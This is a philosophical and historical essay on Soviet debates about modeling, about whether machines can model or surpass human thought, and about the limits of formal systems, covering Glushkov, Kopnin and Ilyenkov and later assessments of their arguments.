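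Soviet philosophers disagreed about what a model is. According to a summary in the Hungarian review column *Folyóirat ismertetések* (1962), V. A. Shtoff argued in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1961 that, for a materialist, the main feature of a model is that it reflects the phenomenon under study. Kocsondi describes the opposite view of A. A. Zinoviev and I. I. Revzin, who considered a model only a means of acquiring knowledge. B. A. Glinsky agreed with them, arguing that an image arises because the object acts on the person who reflects it, whereas a model may have no causal connection with its original.

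Petrov (1970), among others, went further than Shtoff. In *Megismerés és modellezés* ("Knowledge and Modeling"), he tries to show that knowledge is itself a special way of modeling the outside world. Kocsondi objects that this general approach makes every image a model, so the word no longer refers to a particular method of research.

Neither Zhdanov's summary nor the passage in Novik gives Glushkov's position on this question. His definition of information would not settle it, because it leaves out what the information is about. A model must correspond to its object, and Kocsondi states the conditions for this correspondence.

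Two systems are isomorphic if their elements and relations correspond one to one, and a relation holds between elements of one system if and only if the corresponding relation holds between their counterparts in the other. A homomorphism has to preserve relations in only one direction, and several states of the object may then share one counterpart in the model.

The pendulum program is at best a homomorphism, because a warm pendulum and a cold one have the same counterpart in the program if their angles and speeds are equal. To test the correspondence, one can measure the real pendulum's angle and speed, enter them in the program and run it for one step, then let the real pendulum swing for a tenth of a second and measure again. If the results agree within the errors of measurement and calculation, "a tenth of a second later" in the world corresponds to "one step later" in the machine.

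Kocsondi concludes that a model is both a tool and a special kind of image. The similarity between the two systems is objective, but a person must notice it and use one system in place of the other. Outside research, there are only objects with their properties, and no models. He therefore denies that a computer translating a text or controlling a factory is a model of the brain, however much its operations resemble the brain's. He notes that even simple tools resemble human organs in some respect, but nobody calls them models of people.

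This seems the best answer open to Glushkov, and it can also answer Glinsky's point about causes. The pendulum did not act on the computer, but other pendulums acted on the people who measured them, and those people found the equation and wrote the program. Their research provides the causal connection that the theory of reflection requires.

### The part of practice

A model that has corresponded to its object in the cases already tested may not do so in the next one. Kocsondi sets this out as an argument from analogy. If A and B share a number of properties, and A has one more, then B probably has it too. A closer correspondence makes the conclusion more reliable, but a model that matched its object in every respect would be as hard to study as the object itself.

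Marxists held that practice, meaning what people do and make, is the test of truth. In Novik's account, practice also determines what goes into the model before any test. A complex system generally has infinitely many variables, and a researcher can include only some of them. Which ones are essential depends on the task. Novik gives the example of a falling body, where including the effect of the air makes the problem harder and the solution deeper. Similarly, a researcher can ignore the air when calculating where a pendulum will be in two seconds, but not when calculating when it will stop.

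For this reason Novik thinks that "solved or not solved" is too crude a way to judge a problem about a complex system, and that one should ask how good the solution is for a given purpose. He also doubts that a formula could ever fully capture the purpose. A computer can look for the quantity to be optimized, but a person first has to tell it, in some code, what people expect from the process.

Practice tests a model's behavior better than its structure. Novik values the cybernetic approach chiefly because it lets people control systems whose inner workings they do not yet fully know. Success in controlling a system therefore cannot show that the model works inside as the system does. Kunčinas accordingly accepts that a functional study is never enough, and that scientists sooner or later have to examine the structure and the material as well.

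## Can a machine model human thought?

Nine months before his article on information models, Glushkov argued in "Thinking and Cybernetics" that human thinking can also have such models. A reviewer signing as "k. a." summarized this earlier article at length in 1963 in the Hungarian column *Folyóiratismertetések*, and Kopnin quotes its central claim from page 42. The reviewer mostly paraphrases Glushkov's reasoning.

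### The argument of January 1963

According to Glushkov, cybernetics and mathematical logic use exact methods to study the laws of thinking, but only in its informational aspect, the transformation of information. They do not explain thinking completely, because its physiology and social side lie outside their field. This narrow focus lets them ignore many properties of whatever carries the information. For example, a person can add 17 and 25 in the head or on an abacus, and anyone who only wants the sum can ignore the difference between neurons and beads. Glushkov adds that how much one can ignore depends on the task. A doctor studying fatigue, for instance, could not treat the head and the abacus alike.

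Once the carrier of information no longer matters, one kind of process can model another. A universal computer can then model how any control system handles information, as far as people know that system's rules. Glushkov applies this to people and concludes, as in his Moscow talk, that artificial systems can in principle model "any forms of human thinking" on the informational plane.

The weak point in Glushkov's argument is the assumption that human thought follows rules, even when someone writes a good poem or notices that a proof is dull. He needs separate reasons to think that such rules exist and that people can discover them.

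Glushkov's claim about the informational aspect of thinking can be tested, because he says what a complete model would do. It would behave, as far as information is concerned, just as the person does, provided its builders had also modeled exactly everything that acts on the person. A model that gave different answers from the person in the same circumstances would fail this test. Nothing could refute the claim if the informational aspect of thinking were simply whatever a machine can copy.

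### The limits of a formal system

Glushkov himself raises two difficulties. The first concerns formal languages, which have a fixed set of symbols and fixed rules for combining them. He does not rule out that somebody could formalize a human language completely by recording all its rules at one moment, but the formal version would resemble the living language less and less as the language developed.

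Glushkov is stricter about thinking, and holds that no single fixed formal system can capture all of it, or even the part usually called logical thinking. The best-known reason is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose rules a machine could check, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. A mathematician can add that statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will also have a true statement it cannot prove.

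Some philosophers take this theorem as evidence that the mind can do more than any machine. Glushkov thought instead that mathematical logic leaves out the connection between thinking and practice. People act on the world as well as draw conclusions. He regarded cybernetics as the continuation of mathematical logic and thought it shed new light on this connection. He therefore believed that cybernetics leads to a quite different answer from logic on whether thinking can be modeled.

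This reply partly succeeds. A formal system can only draw consequences from its initial axioms, whereas a control system keeps receiving information and may change its own rules in response. But if a machine receives nothing from outside, the program that changes its rules is fixed, and Gödel's limit applies to everything the machine will ever prove. The same would be true of an isolated person whose brain followed a finite set of rules. Gödel's theorem therefore separates people from machines only if no finite set of rules governs human thinking.

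### Are there finitely many rules?

Glushkov's other difficulty is the number of rules. If there are finitely many, he says, people will eventually know them all and can build a system that handles information like a human being. If there are infinitely many, an exact model would take infinitely long to build, and every actual model would differ from the brain even in how it handles information.

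Glushkov thinks it reasonable to suppose that finitely many rules govern the most essential parts of the brain's work, because the brain has finitely many neurons and they work in discrete steps. A dialectical materialist might expect infinitely many rules, since Lenin had taught that matter is inexhaustible. Glushkov accepts that the brain's properties are inexhaustible, like those of every material thing, but replies that only its informational properties are relevant here. He does not treat the question as settled, because scientists did not yet know enough about the brain.

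Even if finitely many rules govern the brain, it does not follow that people will eventually know them all. Three neurons that are each either on or off have 2³ = 8 possible states. If each state determines the next, a table of eight lines describes their behavior completely. Signals from outside make the table longer, but it stays finite if they are also discrete. Ten billion neurons would need 2 to the power of ten billion lines, a number with about three billion digits, and nobody could ever write out that table. The description would be far shorter if each neuron followed a simple rule of its own, but the number of neurons does not show that they do.

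The assumption of discrete steps is also open to question. A neuron either fires or does not, but the time at which it fires can vary continuously. Glushkov could answer that very fine differences carry no information because random disturbances in the brain drown them out. This is plausible, but only experiments can confirm it.

Glushkov argues that even if there are infinitely many rules, engineers could model a large enough set of the most essential ones. As they added more, the model would match the brain for longer. Similarly, adding air resistance to the pendulum program makes it accurate for longer. But air affects the pendulum slowly, while a small omission in a weather forecast can grow into a large error within days, so each extra day of accuracy is harder to achieve. Glushkov's argument depends on the brain being more like the pendulum than the weather.

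However, Glushkov may not need such a close match. A copy of one person would have to make the same choices at the same moments, but a machine that helps to plan an economy only has to reason well.

### Surpassing the maker

Glushkov wanted such machines for practical reasons. He calculated that if the number of researchers kept growing at its current rate, it would increase a thousandfold in a hundred years (doubling about every ten years), and everyone on Earth would be doing scientific work. Kopnin repeats the argument but expects the whole population to be scientists by the end of the twentieth century. Both men meant that this could not happen, so machines would have to take over part of the work.

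Glushkov thought that a machine could be "smarter" than its maker, and that people who deny this usually do so for emotional reasons. He argued that automating mental work would be pointless if machines did it no better than people. People write the program, but the machine is faster and more accurate, and this quantitative difference eventually becomes a qualitative one. He also repeated a point from his 1962 Moscow talk, that a machine can discover facts its maker does not know.

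This could easily have sounded like mechanism to a Soviet philosopher. Glushkov avoided the charge by considering machines in three separate aspects.

| Aspect | What it concerns | Glushkov's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | How a system transforms information, whatever carries it | Machines can and should surpass people, and in some narrow fields already do |
| Social-historical | Who made the machines, sets the main tasks and judges the results | Machines will always be people's helpers and tools |
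| Biological | How life and consciousness arose | On Earth they could arise only in protein bodies |

On the biological aspect, Glushkov repeats Friedrich Engels's description of life as the mode of existence of protein bodies. He adds that the kinds of reflection found in machines could arise only after human consciousness had reached a high level. This is the order a materialist would expect, with matter first, then life and consciousness, and finally machines.

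The division protects the thesis from misreading, because a claim about information does not imply that a computer is alive or belongs to society. However, the aspects may not stay separate in practice. Glushkov accepts that machines can set themselves some tasks, and he wants them to help manage the economy. If people could not check a planning machine, its operators would in effect be following its decisions, even if they still called it a tool. Glushkov calls machines tools mainly because people made them and not the other way round. This is true, but a machine's origin does not determine how much influence it will have later.

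### Machines and humanity as a whole

Glushkov also argued that no machine could ever be smarter than humanity. In his view, humanity is more than the sum of individual people, and its intellectual power is more than the sum of their brains. It also includes everything people have created, and therefore every machine. So however clever a machine becomes, humanity has that machine's abilities as well as its own.

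This follows from the definition of humanity, not from any fact about machines. Even if a machine solved every problem better than all living people working together, Glushkov's conclusion would still hold, because the machine would count as part of humanity. In the same way, a chess club that counted its computer as a member could say that the computer would never be stronger than the club, however well or badly the people in the club played.

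The role of the definition is even clearer in a passage that Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote from a shorter text, also called "Thinking and Cybernetics". Glushkov writes there that the concept of collective human reason "must always include" what people have created to strengthen their minds, and that human reason is truly all-powerful only on this condition. The condition is a rule for using a word, and no experiment could test it.

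The definition also leaves open the factual question of whether a machine's abilities will add to humanity's. They will only if people are able to use the machine and use it sensibly. A group can be less clever than its cleverest member, since the others may ignore good advice.

Glushkov also claims that people will always set the most general tasks and make the final judgment on everything of value, including what machines produce. This claim does not depend on counting machines as part of humanity. It is better understood as a statement about who should decide than as a prediction.

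### Kopnin on understanding and reason

In a 1964 booklet, Kopnin quotes Glushkov's thesis with approval and agrees that the machine's possibilities are "essentially" unlimited. But he calls "machine thinking" only a functional model of human thinking, which can never replace the original. He objects much more strongly to Kolmogorov's claim that people could in principle create living, thinking beings artificially.

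One reason is that machines have no aims of their own. A combine harvester does not eat the grain it gathers, and a computer that controls a salt works has no use for salt. For Kopnin, knowledge begins with human needs. A person sees a future axe in a stone because people need axes, and would not see it from knowing the stone's physical properties alone.

His other reason is a distinction he takes from Kant and Hegel. Understanding (*rassudok*) works with concepts according to a given scheme, without examining the scheme. It mainly divides things up and calculates. Reason (*razum*) examines the concepts and can replace the scheme with a new one. Kopnin's example is the physicist Albert Michelson's failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz used understanding when he tried to explain this result while keeping the ether, whereas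 Einstein used reason when he saw in it the basis for a new theory.

Thinking needs both understanding and reason. Kopnin compares understanding without reason to Sancho Panza, who can tell a windmill from a giant but cannot imagine anything beyond what he knows. Don Quixote has reason without understanding, so he has noble ideas but mistakes a nag for a knight's horse. Engels held that animals share the methods of understanding with people, including induction and deduction. Kopnin extends this claim to machines, which he says show understanding in its purest form and surpass any individual person at it.

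Kopnin nevertheless refuses to set limits for machines. The French neurologist Paul Cossa had listed things they could not do, such as learning, criticizing and inventing. Kopnin answers that engineers keep overcoming such limits, and he notes that they were already working on machines that learn. In 1958 the computing center in Kyiv had used a computer to check proofs in a new area of mathematics. Kopnin also thinks that setting limits for machines means setting limits for people, because machines are people's tools. A new idea of reason eventually becomes a system with definite rules, and a machine can then take over the calculations while people look for the next idea.

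These positions are hard to reconcile. Reason is a form of human thinking, so if machines can model every form, they can model reason too. Kopnin could reply that a machine might reproduce the results of reason without having reason. But then having reason would depend on being a human subject rather than on what the machine can do, so even a machine that replaced an old theory with a better one would not count as having it.

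In places Kopnin treats the question as a matter of definition. He says the word "reason" does not literally apply to a machine. He also says that if a machine really had thought, will and feelings, and could reproduce and evolve, it would stop being a machine and become a human being. On these terms, no possible machine could be a counterexample to his view, and the same is true of Glushkov's claim about humanity.

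### Ilyenkov's objection

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) combined Marx with Hegel and Spinoza and was among the most influential thinkers of the late Soviet period, according to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*. In a 1962 encyclopedia article, he wrote that it is the person with a brain who thinks, in unity with the outside world, not the brain as such. This claim predates Glushkov's January article, so it cannot be a reply to it, but it challenges the step from neurons to thinking.

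*The Philosophical Disability of Reason* (Chukhrov, 2020) discusses four texts that Ilyenkov wrote on machines and philosophy between 1966 and his death. In one, a 1978 satire, a bored scholar combines the study of dogs with the study of cinema and lists the academicians he hopes to work with. According to Chukhrov, one of the names distorts Glushkov's. The joke is about Glushkov's standing and does not answer his argument, so we have to apply Ilyenkov's general position to that argument.

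As Chukhrov explains that position, consciousness is social from the start, and the brain is a secondary organ that serves it. Ilyenkov's example is Alexander Suvorov, a deafblind man who earned a university degree and became a psychologist. A student once asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed if everything in the mind comes from the senses. He answered that he saw and heard with the eyes of his friends and of all humankind.

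Suvorov's life is good evidence that a mind needs other people, but weaker evidence that the brain is secondary, because his brain had to learn the finger alphabet through which others spoke to him. Kopnin gives the similar example of children said to have grown up among wolves without language or human thought. He admits that some biologists doubt these stories and asks the reader to treat them as a thought experiment if necessary. On this account, two children could start life with similar brains and end up thinking very differently.

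Glushkov has a partial answer, because his complete model must also include everything that acts on the person, which would have to cover language, upbringing and a lifetime of conversation. He can therefore accept that society shapes thinking. Ilyenkov would object that people think by working and talking together, so society is more than a source of signals for a brain that already thinks. This is a strong objection to explaining thinking by studying neurons alone, but it does not show that a machine with a suitable history could never do what a thinking person does.

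Chukhrov also argues against programming a human consciousness on the grounds that a person's reason changes too quickly for anyone to use it as an input. Glushkov had conceded something similar when he said that a formalized language captures only one moment, but he thought that people could keep improving the model. Ilyenkov holds that turning living thought into rules changes its nature, and that no one can recover the living thought from the rules. Chukhrov contrasts this view with a 1979 book by Veniamin Pushkin and Ursul, in which Pushkin argues that rule-bound understanding is simply reason that has taken a fixed form over time.

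Ilyenkov's satire *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968) makes a related point about contradictions. A machine called the "thinking ear" learns to hear every sound on Earth, so it has nothing left to learn, but its program still requires it to improve. The other machines send such contradictions to a Black Box, where they disappear. In Ilyenkov's view, a thinking person would have to work through them. The story illustrates his view of thinking, but it is not evidence of what real machines can do.

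Chukhrov writes that, on Ilyenkov's view, anyone who wanted to reproduce thought digitally would have to create an entire civilization of machines, independent of the human one. Kopnin's test for life on other planets is similar. He would ask whether the creatures changed nature and lived in social relations with one another, not what their brains were made of. Meeting either condition would be much harder than building a model of a brain, but neither requires protein, so these conditions, at least, would not rule out thought in a machine because of its material.

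### The assessment of 2022

Pikhorovych and Samarskyi criticize Glushkov on grounds close to Ilyenkov's. They say he shared the most absurd prejudices of his time about thinking, above all the belief that consciousness is a function of the individual brain. If that were true, reproducing the brain's activity would be enough to create artificial intelligence. They also consider his idea of "informational immortality" very naive. According to this idea, a computer could record a person's consciousness and keep it working after the person's death.

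They nevertheless think that his practical aims led him to a better view. They quote his statement that cybernetics should model thinking as well as explain it, and use the models to automate mental work. In their opinion, this brings human practice into the definition of thinking, as Hegel and Marx had done. They recall Marx's remark that philosophers had only interpreted the world, whereas the point was to change it. They call Glushkov a "practical materialist" and say he meant practice in the most general sense, because he wanted to change how society organizes production.

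The passage they quote does not fully support this. In it, Glushkov describes the purpose of cybernetics, which does not define what cybernetics studies. The January article is better evidence, since Glushkov says there that mathematical logic leaves out the connection between thinking and practice. But he then argues from the number of neurons in the brain.

Their criticism of that argument is fair, but it does not apply to everything Glushkov wrote. When he compares machines with humanity, he locates intelligence in people together with everything they have made, and explicitly says it is not in a sum of individual brains. This view is much closer to Ilyenkov's than the argument from neurons is, and Glushkov makes both arguments in the same article.
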